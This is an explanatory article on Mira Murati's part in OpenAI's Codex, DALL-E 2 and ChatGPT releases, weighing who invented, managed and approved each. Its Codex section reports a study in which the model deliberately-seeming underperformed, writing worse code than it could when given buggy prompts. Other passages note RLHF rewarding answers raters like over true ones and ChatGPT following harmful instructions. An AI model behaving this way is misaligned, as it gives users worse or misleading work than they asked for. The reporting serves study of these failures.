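# Mira Murati's role in building DALL-E 2, Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI

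## What Murati's job was, and what it means to have led these products

Mira Murati is an Albanian-born engineer and executive who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company, from June 2018 to September 2024, and was its chief technology officer from May 2022. During those six years OpenAI went from publishing research to selling products. The best known are Codex, a 2021 model that writes computer code and first powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot; DALL-E 2, a 2022 system that makes images from written descriptions; and the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Profiles of Murati routinely credit her with all three. She led the work in a sense that her job titles support well, but other people invented the methods, and there is much less evidence about who decided that a product was ready.

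### From laboratory to company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When Murati joined, it had 40 or 50 people and was "essentially a research lab", she recalled to Robison and Lev-Ram in *Who is Mira Murati?* (2023). Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and reason about as wide a range of things as a person can. Money was the obstacle, because the most impressive AI systems tended to be those that used the most computing power, which OpenAI had to rent. Fortune (2019) pointed out that many of its rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, had also reduced his commitment in early 2018.

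In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company and expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their stake. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also kept control of the company. Microsoft invested that July. Murati explained to Robison and Lev-Ram that "these supercomputers are expensive".

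The new company had investors but nothing to sell. It employed around 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy. OpenAI said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had built safe AGI, a position it held for fifteen months.

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, which sold access to GPT-3, a large language model. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described it as technology that helps developers create apps that understand human language. In TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023), Murati later defined a large language model as "a big neural net that's been trained to predict the next word". A neural net is a program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings, which training gradually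 adjusts to improve its predictions, rather than from rules written by hand. A model that is good at continuing text can do many tasks, because a user can show it a few examples of a task and have it continue the pattern. It can also produce a likely sentence that is false, and Murati told TIME that making up facts was a "core challenge".

Customers used GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which connects one company's software to another's. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran the model and returned its continuation of the text. Customers never received a copy of the model.

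Murati signed the launch post with Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's technology chief, and their colleague Peter Welinder. In it OpenAI (2020) said it was selling a product because it needed funds and wanted to learn what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world. It gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would pay for research, safety and policy work. Smaller businesses could use a model that was too expensive for them to run. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model, which would be impossible once the model was public. The company first opened the API to a restricted group, including Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet. It reviewed each app before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. By September the company had received tens of thousands of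 requests for access and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

### How OpenAI trained and tested the models

A model that only continues text makes an awkward assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. OpenAI's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in its ChatGPT announcement (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. The trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as a person would. It then adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that earned high scores, and repeated the process several times.

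RLHF trains a model to give answers that raters like, which are not always true. OpenAI acknowledged that the reinforcement learning stage had "no source of truth". It also blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers' preference for long answers that looked comprehensive.

Red-teaming comes later, when there is a prototype. OpenAI asks people to try to make the system fail or do harm before it is released to the public. Murati explained the procedure to Robison and Lev-Ram using an image model as an example. If the model is very good at photorealistic faces, red-teamers look for the worst things a person could do with that ability, and for harmful bias. The team then adds restrictions and checks the output again, because a restriction can also make the product "completely useless or really frustrating to work with". By her account, OpenAI starts strict with a new technology and loosens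 the rules as it learns more.

### Murati's posts and duties

Murati's background was in products. She had been a senior product manager on Tesla's Model X and then vice president of product and engineering at Leap Motion, an augmented-reality startup.

*Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame* (Smith, 2025) reports that she joined OpenAI in June 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. Applied AI was OpenAI's name for turning research models into services that outsiders can use. Cloud Wars instead describes her as starting as a researcher who worked on supercomputing strategy and managed research teams. A speaker biography from MIT Technology Review states, without giving dates, that she led hardware strategy, managed the reinforcement learning and safety research teams, and led product and deployment. These accounts may well describe one job, since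 OpenAI had no products then, which left little applied work to do, and its most pressing practical problem was getting enough computers. *Mira Murati*, a biography on the website of the company Unlearn, incorrectly lists her as chief technology officer "since 2018"; OpenAI listed Brockman in that post in March 2019.

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) made Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, citing her "strong leadership during our API rollout". The same announcement covered the departure of Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. OpenAI expected his new project to "focus less on product development and more on research", while its own reorganisation tied research, product and safety more closely together and put Murati in charge of much of that work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called safety "a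 key part of Mira's new role". Murati said that putting models into products gave OpenAI "experience with safe deployment", an argument she repeated for years.

Murati became chief technology officer on 5 May 2022. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, Altman (2022) wrote that she had led research, product and partnerships for the past 18 months. Brockman became president and concentrated on training the flagship systems. Brad Lightcap, the new chief operating officer, was to work with the Applied AI teams on business and commercial strategy, so selling the products was not Murati's job alone. Robison and Lev-Ram report that she helped oversee the deal that brought a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner. When the board made her interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, OpenAI described her as the leader of its "research, product, and safety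 functions". Brice (2024) reported her resignation on 25 September 2024.

### Who built Codex, DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT

Saying that someone built a product can mean that they invented the method, managed the people who made it, or decided to release it. Press descriptions don't consistently separate these meanings. TIME called Murati "the creator of ChatGPT" in a headline, but the article said that she led the teams behind ChatGPT and DALL-E. Smith wrote in a Fortune profile, first drafted with generative AI, that she "helped create ChatGPT". The venture capital firm a16z said more carefully that she "oversaw the development and release" of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says in its biography of OpenAI cofounder John Schulman that he "led the creation of ChatGPT", and VentureBeat called the researcher Aditya Ramesh the inventor of DALL-E.

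Credit for the invention goes mainly to the researchers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the scientific paper on Codex, has 58 authors. The first six, marked as equal contributors, are Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek, Heewoo Jun, Qiming Yuan, Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto and Jared Kaplan. Murati is 51st. In machine learning, the people who did most of the work usually come first and senior figures often come last. The names near hers include Welinder, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Her position fits a manager better than someone who trained the model, although author order is only a rough guide.

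The division is clearer for DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the web page that introduced the system, credits the research to five people: Ramesh, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alex Nichol, Casey Chu and Mark Chen. Murati appears only among the 27 people OpenAI thanked for help and feedback. The research paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), does not name her in its acknowledgements.

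She is also missing from the ChatGPT announcement, where OpenAI acknowledged 87 people, beginning with Schulman, Barret Zoph and Christina Kim.

Murati's absence from the 2022 ChatGPT credits is good evidence that she did not design or train ChatGPT, but almost no evidence about whether she managed the project or approved its launch. Altman and Sutskever are missing from the same list, and nobody supposes that OpenAI launched the product without its chief executive. Brockman is on it, probably because he still wrote code; Altman's 2022 update singled out Brockman's "personal coding contributions". The credits for both ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 mostly record hands-on work and had no category for executives. OpenAI later added one, and listed Murati and Altman under "Executive Leadership" in the credits for o1, a model from September 2024.

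The evidence for Murati's role as a manager is strong, and the DALL-E 2 credits help show what that role involved. Of the 45 people OpenAI listed, five were researchers, 21 were under engineering, design, product and prototyping, and 19 were under communications, policy, legal, operations, safety and security. Somebody had to get these groups to agree on what the system should refuse to draw, who could use it and when. Altman gave Murati credit for this a month after DALL-E 2 first appeared, calling her "instrumental in bringing these functions together" for the release. Satya Nadella, in *Mira Murati*, a tribute for TIME, praised her ability to assemble teams that combined technical expertise with "commercial acumen". Both men had reasons to be generous, Altman because he was announcing a promotion and Nadella because he runs Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. But they praised the same skill,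 and it is the one you would expect from her titles.

It is harder to establish who decided on release. Murati's signature on the API post suggests that she had a say in the terms of that launch. She told TIME that "we picked dialogue specifically" for ChatGPT because conversation lets people correct the model, and that "we" felt some trepidation about releasing it. Because she said "we", it is unclear whether the choice was hers, Altman's or the group's.

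The organisation chart does not settle it either. Altman and Brockman both ranked above Murati. When Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, he wrote in a message published by OpenAI that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company" and had never worked out how to show that on the chart. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports testimony in which Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". If that is accurate, even people inside OpenAI may not always have known who had approved what.

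## Limited release: Codex, GitHub Copilot and DALL-E 2

OpenAI gave Codex a limited release in 2021 and DALL-E 2 one in 2022, opening each to a restricted group first and widening access as it found and fixed problems. It had used this method, which it called "phased deployment", with the GPT-3 API in 2020. The DALL-E 2 preview began with a few trusted users, and OpenAI slowly added more as it gained confidence in its safety systems. Fast Company Middle East described Murati as "at the helm" of OpenAI's strategy for testing its tools.

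A limited release makes a system safer only if early users run into the problems later users would have met and the company fixes them before letting more people in. There is better evidence that this happened with DALL-E 2 than with Codex.

### How GPT-3 became Codex

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Its engineers had talked for years about software that could write code, but always concluded that the models weren't good enough. They changed their minds in June 2020 because of GPT-3. In GitHub's account of the project, the engineer Albert Ziegler recalled that the model solved about half of the self-contained programming problems his team gave it. The team built a chatbot to answer coding questions, but dropped it after finding that suggestions worked better inside the editor where a programmer was already typing.

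OpenAI then sent GitHub a series of more specialised models. One handled only Python, another JavaScript, and another many languages. To the engineers' surprise, the multilingual model avoided problems that the JavaScript model had.

To train the Python research models described in the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects in May 2020. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. They then took GPT-3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and continued training them on this code, still to predict what comes next. The researchers were surprised that starting from GPT-3 did not produce a better model than starting from scratch, though it made training faster. GitHub Copilot ran on a separate production version.

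### What Codex could do

To measure the result, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, which the model could have seen in training. Each problem gives the name of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the code, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic checks, of which there are about eight on average.

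The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, a freely available model from outside OpenAI, solved 11.4%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct solution for 70.2% of the problems according to the paper's summary, or 72.3% according to its results table.

The researchers generated 200 attempts per problem and counted the correct ones, because making only 100 attempts and looking for a success would have left the result too dependent on luck. If *n* is the number of attempts generated and *c* is the number that were correct, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts picked at random is correct is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* picks are failures. If 20 of the 200 attempts are correct,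 one pick has a 10% chance of success, and 100 picks almost certainly include a success.

The higher figure is less useful to a programmer than it looks, because someone has to identify the correct attempt among the 100. The researchers could do that only because they had the automatic checks, which a programmer waiting for a suggestion usually doesn't have. Chen and colleagues tried a more realistic method on an improved version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When they kept only the one of the 100 attempts to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

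Codex was particularly weak at following long instructions. Each extra step in a chain of simple operations cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. The researchers also expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course to solve more of the problems than Codex.

### The hazards

Chen and colleagues worried most that people would rely on Codex too much. It could suggest code that looked right but did not do what the user intended, and beginners were the least likely to notice. It could also produce insecure code, so they advised that qualified people review its output before running it. They thought Codex did not yet make malicious software materially easier to write, but expected more powerful models to need further study. Codex could also be prompted to write racist remarks in code comments.

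One experiment tested Codex for what the researchers called misalignment, when a model can do what the user wants but does something else. They gave Codex prompts containing code with subtle bugs. It then wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. Codex had learned to continue text in the most likely way, so it tended to continue buggy code with more buggy code. The gap grew with the size of the model, so a bigger Codex would probably not have fixed the problem.

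### How access to Codex widened

GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot to a limited number of users on 29 June 2021. In August OpenAI invited businesses and developers to build on Codex through a private test version of its API. Access was free at first, and OpenAI reviewed applications and scaled them up in steps, as it had with GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) reported that 70 applications were using Codex by May 2022. The coding site Replit, for example, used it to explain code in plain language. Copilot had tens of thousands of users by then, and was suggesting about 35% of their code in some programming languages. Microsoft announced that Copilot would become generally available that summer, and it became a paid subscription.

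Early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python to someone working in a different language. GitHub's engineers largely fixed this by adding the file's name and location to the text they sent to the model. They also began including similar passages from other files the programmer had open, and users accepted many more suggestions. These changes made Copilot more useful, but they are weak evidence about safety, since programmers can easily accept insecure suggestions.

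OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a different product, a software engineering agent launched in May 2025 that works on many tasks in parallel.

### The copyright dispute

Programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. Open-source licenses let others reuse code under certain conditions, commonly that any copy keeps the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the notice.

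OpenAI's researchers had anticipated the issue. Chen and colleagues cited a study in which fewer than 0.1% of outputs matched code from the training data, and said the matches were common expressions that appeared there repeatedly. They also cited earlier work treating training on public internet data as fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

The courts have not decided whether that is right. The main dispute has been over a narrower rule in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering the information that identifies a work's owner. The trial judge dismissed the programmers' claim under this rule, then allowed them an early appeal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* (2024). They lost the appeal on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), writing for the appeals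 court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy.

The court refused to consider the programmers' second theory, about how the companies used the code as input to the models. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* (2026), the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the lawsuit an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal, and neither would directly settle whether a company may train a model on public code without permission.

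### DALL-E 2 in stages

OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The preview started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The post's timeline dates the preview to March and the paid version to June, but OpenAI's announcements from the time show that both came a month later.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced on 18 May that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. Users had made more than 3 million images by then. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. This rate is reassuring, but it excludes any violations that OpenAI's detection missed, and OpenAI had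 mostly picked these users for being trustworthy.

On 20 July, OpenAI started inviting a million people to the paid beta. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 each month after that. Each credit covered one request, which normally returned four images, and another 115 credits cost $15. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also announced that users could sell the images they made, including those from the preview.

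OpenAI dropped the waiting list in late September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. Developers could build DALL-E into their own apps from 3 November, and it had more than 3 million users by then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). OpenAI replaced DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3 in late 2023, and in March 2025 it moved ChatGPT to a newer system, GPT Image.

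### Faces, violence and sexual images

Early DALL-E 2 images on social media showed plenty of koalas and pandas but hardly any human faces. According to a WIRED article reprinted by Machine Learning Times, this was because the outside experts who red-teamed the system had found that its pictures of people could be too biased to release. OpenAI acknowledged the bias in its document on the system's risks, using images of lawyers and flight attendants as examples, according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. The other concern was that a convincing picture of a real person could mislead people about what that person had done.

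During the preview, OpenAI asked users not to share realistic images that included faces. By July it had replaced this request with technical limits. DALL-E 2 rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and blocked attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. OpenAI also banned violent, adult and political images. The company enforced its rules by filtering requests and uploads, monitoring use with software and human reviewers, and removing the most explicit images from the training data.

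The clearest example of the preview working as intended came in July, when OpenAI used early users' reports of biased images to develop and test a remedy. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes the change: when someone asked for a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender, the system produced a more varied set of people. OpenAI later confirmed that it did this by adding words to the request that the user did not see. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The model itself had not changed, so the remedy made the images more varied without correcting the underlying bias.

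### A correction that caused another bias

OpenAI had found a related problem earlier, in its own tests. In an Associated Press interview with O'Brien (2023), reprinted in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Murati used the problem to explain why safety measures need constant checking. She said that OpenAI "adjusted the ratio of female and male images in the training dataset" to reduce harmful bias in DALL-E. This produced a different bias, because many of the images were sexual, and OpenAI had to adjust the data again.

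*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI's technical account, runs in the opposite direction. OpenAI started by filtering out sexual and violent images. To recognise them, it trained classifiers, which are programs that sort images into categories. It began with a few hundred labelled examples of each kind and added more where the classifiers made mistakes. It set the classifiers to be strict because it reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the training images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

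OpenAI then compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model. One was trained on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced images of almost only men.

OpenAI counted words in the captions to find out why. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, so a filter for sexual images removed more pictures of women. It also suggested that the classifiers themselves might be biased. The difference between 14% and 6% doesn't obviously account for the near-disappearance of female chief executives.

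The remedy was reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in training. OpenAI explained this with cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50 of 100 cat photos and 75 of 100 dog photos, dogs make up only a third of the remaining collection, and a model trained on it will draw too few of them. Counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the balance.

There were hundreds of millions of images, too many to weight by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the full collection or the filtered one. If it put the chance of the full collection at 80%, the image received a weight of four (80 divided by 20). This gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had removed too often. After reweighting, the 14% fall in frequency shrank to 1%, and the 6% fall became a 1% rise. The aim was only to undo the distortion that the filter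 had added, so the original data's lean towards male chief executives remained.

The two accounts disagree about the order of events. Murati said that OpenAI adjusted the balance of men and women and then ran into sexual images, but according to OpenAI's post, the company removed sexual images first and then found an imbalance between men and women. She may have been describing a different round of adjustments, but it is more likely that she reversed the order when condensing the story for an interview. The post is the better source because it dates from 2022, closer to the work, and gives the measurements. The press report in the AI Incident Database also puts the filtering of sexual content first. Murati's general point, that fixing one bias can create another, holds in either order. The problem also outlasted DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a safety report on the next version,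 again discussed sexualised images of women and biases that a filter may have learned.

OpenAI also checked whether its image models copied their training data, the same worry that led to the lawsuit over Copilot. It gave an earlier internal model 50,000 captions from the training data and found that a few hundred of the resulting images were copies. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the collection, and found no copies when it repeated the test. People who compared the results slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller collection.

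### How Murati described these systems

Murati's fullest published account of this work from before ChatGPT is *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022), an essay for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She argued that models like GPT-3 would take over routine work and leave people free for the creative part. She compared a programmer joining an existing project to a writer continuing someone else's half-finished novel. She wrote that Codex could scan millions of lines of code and explain what each section did, saving "countless hours of work".

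Her example for design was the first version of DALL-E, which had produced avocado-shaped armchairs. She argued that such tools would give designers "a team of assistants to take on their most rote tasks" rather than put them out of a job, and would give small businesses abilities that only large organisations had been able to afford.

Murati offered no evidence for the prediction about jobs, and she overstated what Codex could do. According to OpenAI's August 2021 announcement, the model had a working memory of 14 kilobytes of Python code, a few hundred lines, so it could only have worked through millions of lines in small pieces. It was also worse at explaining code than at writing it. When Chen and colleagues trained a version to write descriptions of programs, they judged 20.3% of its first attempts correct, against 32.2% for a comparable model writing the programs.

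She was more direct about the harms of language models. A model reflects the data it learned from, so a health care provider whose system had learned from one group of patients might serve others badly. Misinformation, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) had been limited by the number of people available to write them, and GPT models lowered that barrier "significantly". The models also always generated an answer, "even if it is nonsensical", because they could not indicate when they lacked the knowledge to respond. As a remedy, she proposed training models with human feedback, which OpenAI had begun to do with a set of models called InstructGPT. She did not mention insecure code or over-reliance, although the Codex paper she had co-authored the year before covered both.

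In October 2022, shortly after DALL-E 2 opened to everyone, Murati reached a much larger audience through an interview with the comedian Trevor Noah, then the host of *The Daily Show*. The Prompt Hunt Newsletter, which covered AI tools, compared the interview to Bill Gates trying to explain the internet to David Letterman.

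## The research preview: how ChatGPT was released

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had no waiting list, unlike DALL-E 2, which had taken almost six months to reach everyone. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use it for free from the first day, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the time.

OpenAI called the release a research preview, its label for a public release meant to gather feedback and not yet presented as a finished product. It had used the same label for the first stage of DALL-E 2, when it chose who could use the system. For ChatGPT, the label described the purpose of the release and did not limit how many people could use it.

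### What was new

Most of the technology behind ChatGPT already existed. OpenAI built it by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its original training in early 2022. Companies were already paying to use models from this series through OpenAI's API.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*. The team liked WebGPT's conversational format and gave GPT-3.5 a similar one. They called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5" before shortening the name.

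OpenAI then used RLHF to adapt the model to dialogue and released it free on a simple web page. The bigger change was that the public could now use a general-purpose system directly. Until then, they had mostly used these models through apps built by API customers.

OpenAI kept some control by running the model on its own computers and using a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. It expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes followed harmful instructions, guessed what ambiguous questions meant instead of asking, and could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question.

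### Whether it was really a research preview

OpenAI let users rate ChatGPT's answers and report bad ones, and it ran a contest that offered up to $500 in API credits for useful reports. In a notice on the opening screen, preserved on a page titled *ChatGPT*, OpenAI said its goal was to get outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. It also warned users that trainers might read their conversations and that ChatGPT was not intended to give advice. The Verge reports that within weeks the team was releasing updates in response to complaints, including that answers were too long.

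OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" but announced no end date or user limit, and by February 2023 it was selling a $20 monthly subscription. That same month, Murati told TIME that ChatGPT was still at a research stage, so she did not want to say with much confidence what problem it solved. The label fits the first two months well, but after that ChatGPT was a product that OpenAI was also studying.

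The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside OpenAI. Employees put it on laptop stickers, according to an Atlantic passage that Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted on his blog. OpenAI has since used the "research preview" label much more loosely. Willison noted that in January 2025 the company applied it to Operator, a web-browsing agent available only to customers paying $200 a month.

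### Who decided to launch it

OpenAI nearly didn't release the chatbot. In autumn 2022, Altman and his colleagues shelved it to work on tools for specific fields, according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025). They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had caused a surge of interest in AI.

The people who built ChatGPT gave The Verge a compatible account. They had considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman, the cofounder who led the research, argued for keeping it general. They also disagreed about timing. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4, a much stronger model already in development, or at least for something more polished. Facebook had just withdrawn its AI system Galactica after it generated false research.

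Two of the researchers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, said that Schulman cast the deciding vote. He and Altman pushed for an early release because they thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. With two weeks left in November, Schulman chose the last day of the month for the release.

According to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reposted by Tony (2023), an executive told staff outside the project in mid-November that OpenAI would release a free chatbot in two weeks, which confused employees who had spent the year working towards GPT-4. The passage does not name the executive.

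The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Most of the system existed by then, but Kim recalled that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities, so they spent much of the two weeks red-teaming it. They had earlier tried the chatbot with about 50 friends and family members. Fedus remembered only about 10% of them using it every day, although two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

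Fedus and Kim are the best sources on the team's discussions, but they were speaking two years later and about a colleague they had worked with closely. Schulman's deciding vote could settle an argument within the team, but OpenAI probably could not have launched a public service without Altman's agreement, and Fedus and Kim say he was in favour.

Murati's part is less clear. According to a Financial Times profile, reposted by Today in the Markets as *OpenAI's Mira Murati*, her team finished preparing the release on the evening of 29 November and she went home as on any other night. This fits her role as a manager, but we can't tell from it whether she proposed the launch, argued for waiting or had to approve it. She, Altman or Brockman may have been the executive who made the mid-November announcement.

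### How Murati explained the launch

Murati discussed the release in four interviews during 2023.

| Date | Interview | What she said about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| February | TIME | OpenAI felt "some trepidation" and did not expect so much excitement. It chose dialogue because a user can question an answer that looks wrong. |
| April | Associated Press, in SecurityWeek | OpenAI knew the model's limitations from API customers. After trying the chatbot with a small, trusted group, it needed data from more people. |
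| June | Financial Times, in Today in the Markets | Her expectations were too low by at least a factor of ten (the newspaper's paraphrase). |
| October | Fortune, by Robison and Lev-Ram | OpenAI expected something significant and prepared for it, but the preparations were irrelevant within hours. Staff were not very impressed, because they already used GPT-4. |

The trepidation she described in February might seem at odds with the "high confidence" about the model's limitations that she described in April.

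Confidence about the model's faults was compatible with trepidation about what the public would do with it, because knowing that a model makes up facts is a good reason to be nervous about giving it to people who may believe them. Kim told The Verge that the team worried about people finding harmful uses and expected the public to respond with either indifference or contempt.

Still, Murati's April answer makes ChatGPT sound better tested than it was. API customers had used the underlying models, mostly inside their own apps, but only the small group had tried the version adapted to open-ended conversation. Murati later described this gap at a conference run by the software company Qualtrics. She said that seeing what a model could do across many subjects was "completely different" from predicting its performance statistically, according to Customer Contact Week Digital's *OpenAI's CTO Breaks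 Down the Top 3 Unexpected Outcomes of ChatGPT's Launch*.

Murati's reasons for choosing dialogue and for wanting more users complement each other. When a user objects to an answer, the model can try again within that conversation, but the objection does not change the model. OpenAI has to collect such exchanges and train a later version on them, so dialogue produced the kind of data that Murati said the company lacked. Dialogue helped less with invented facts, because a user has to suspect that an answer is wrong before questioning it.

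The statements about expectations are harder to compare because "significant" is vague. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. If the Financial Times was referring to that figure, Murati had expected 100,000 or fewer, about the same as her colleagues. The preparations can't have been extensive. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have launched just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be.

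A plausible explanation for the misjudgment is that employees were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, a better model that the public had never seen. Brockman told Forbes much the same, saying that "none of us were that enamored by it". Schulman was more optimistic, telling MIT Technology Review that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, though not mainstream popularity.

### What staff expected, and how many people came

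The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, reported in November 2023 that many OpenAI employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. Tech Policy Press notes that the article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. One employee described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

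The Verge describes an internal poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody suggested a million, and others called that wildly optimistic. Hardly anyone came close in either account, but the guess of a million conflicts with the 100,000 maximum unless there were two polls or the million was a passing remark.

OpenAI did safety work before releasing ChatGPT. The team red-teamed the system, and the launch credits include Jan Leike, who worked on making models behave as users intend. But some safety employees reportedly didn't notice the launch, so OpenAI can't have consulted everyone whose job was to find problems. With DALL-E 2, OpenAI had months to correct such oversights while it let people in gradually, whereas ChatGPT went from about 50 testers to a million users in five days.

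Users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Later user figures are less certain. Robison and Lev-Ram repeated the widely quoted claim that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users after two months, but the New York Times reported more than 30 million, citing two people who knew the figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the lower figure much more reliable because the higher one came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million was 300 times the highest guess in the betting pool, although that guess covered only the first week.

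### The fear of a rival's chatbot

Murati said OpenAI launched ChatGPT to get feedback and data. According to a New York Times report repeated by The Verge, another motive was that some people at OpenAI worried competitors would release chatbots first. The worry was reasonable, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that was also trained with human feedback and could search the internet.

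Altman was thinking about rivals when he planned releases. On 1 October 2022 he emailed the board about publishing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability (the company behind Stable Diffusion) or someone else did. He thought such releases discouraged others from publishing similar models and made it harder for new efforts to get funding. Willison (2026) quoted the email after it became public in a lawsuit. The email concerns a different model, so it is evidence of how Altman thought that autumn but doesn't show why he backed ChatGPT.

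The timing is a better clue to OpenAI's motives. A need for data explains why the company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, but not the two-week deadline. Competition explains the deadline, and Altman and Schulman's general impatience to put AI in people's hands might too. Low expectations don't rule out either explanation, since a company can hurry to be first with something it expects few people to use. Competition was probably one of several motives, but how much it mattered to Murati is unknown.

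### What the board knew

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Fortune (2024) reported. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, so her complaint can only concern the members who did not work at OpenAI.

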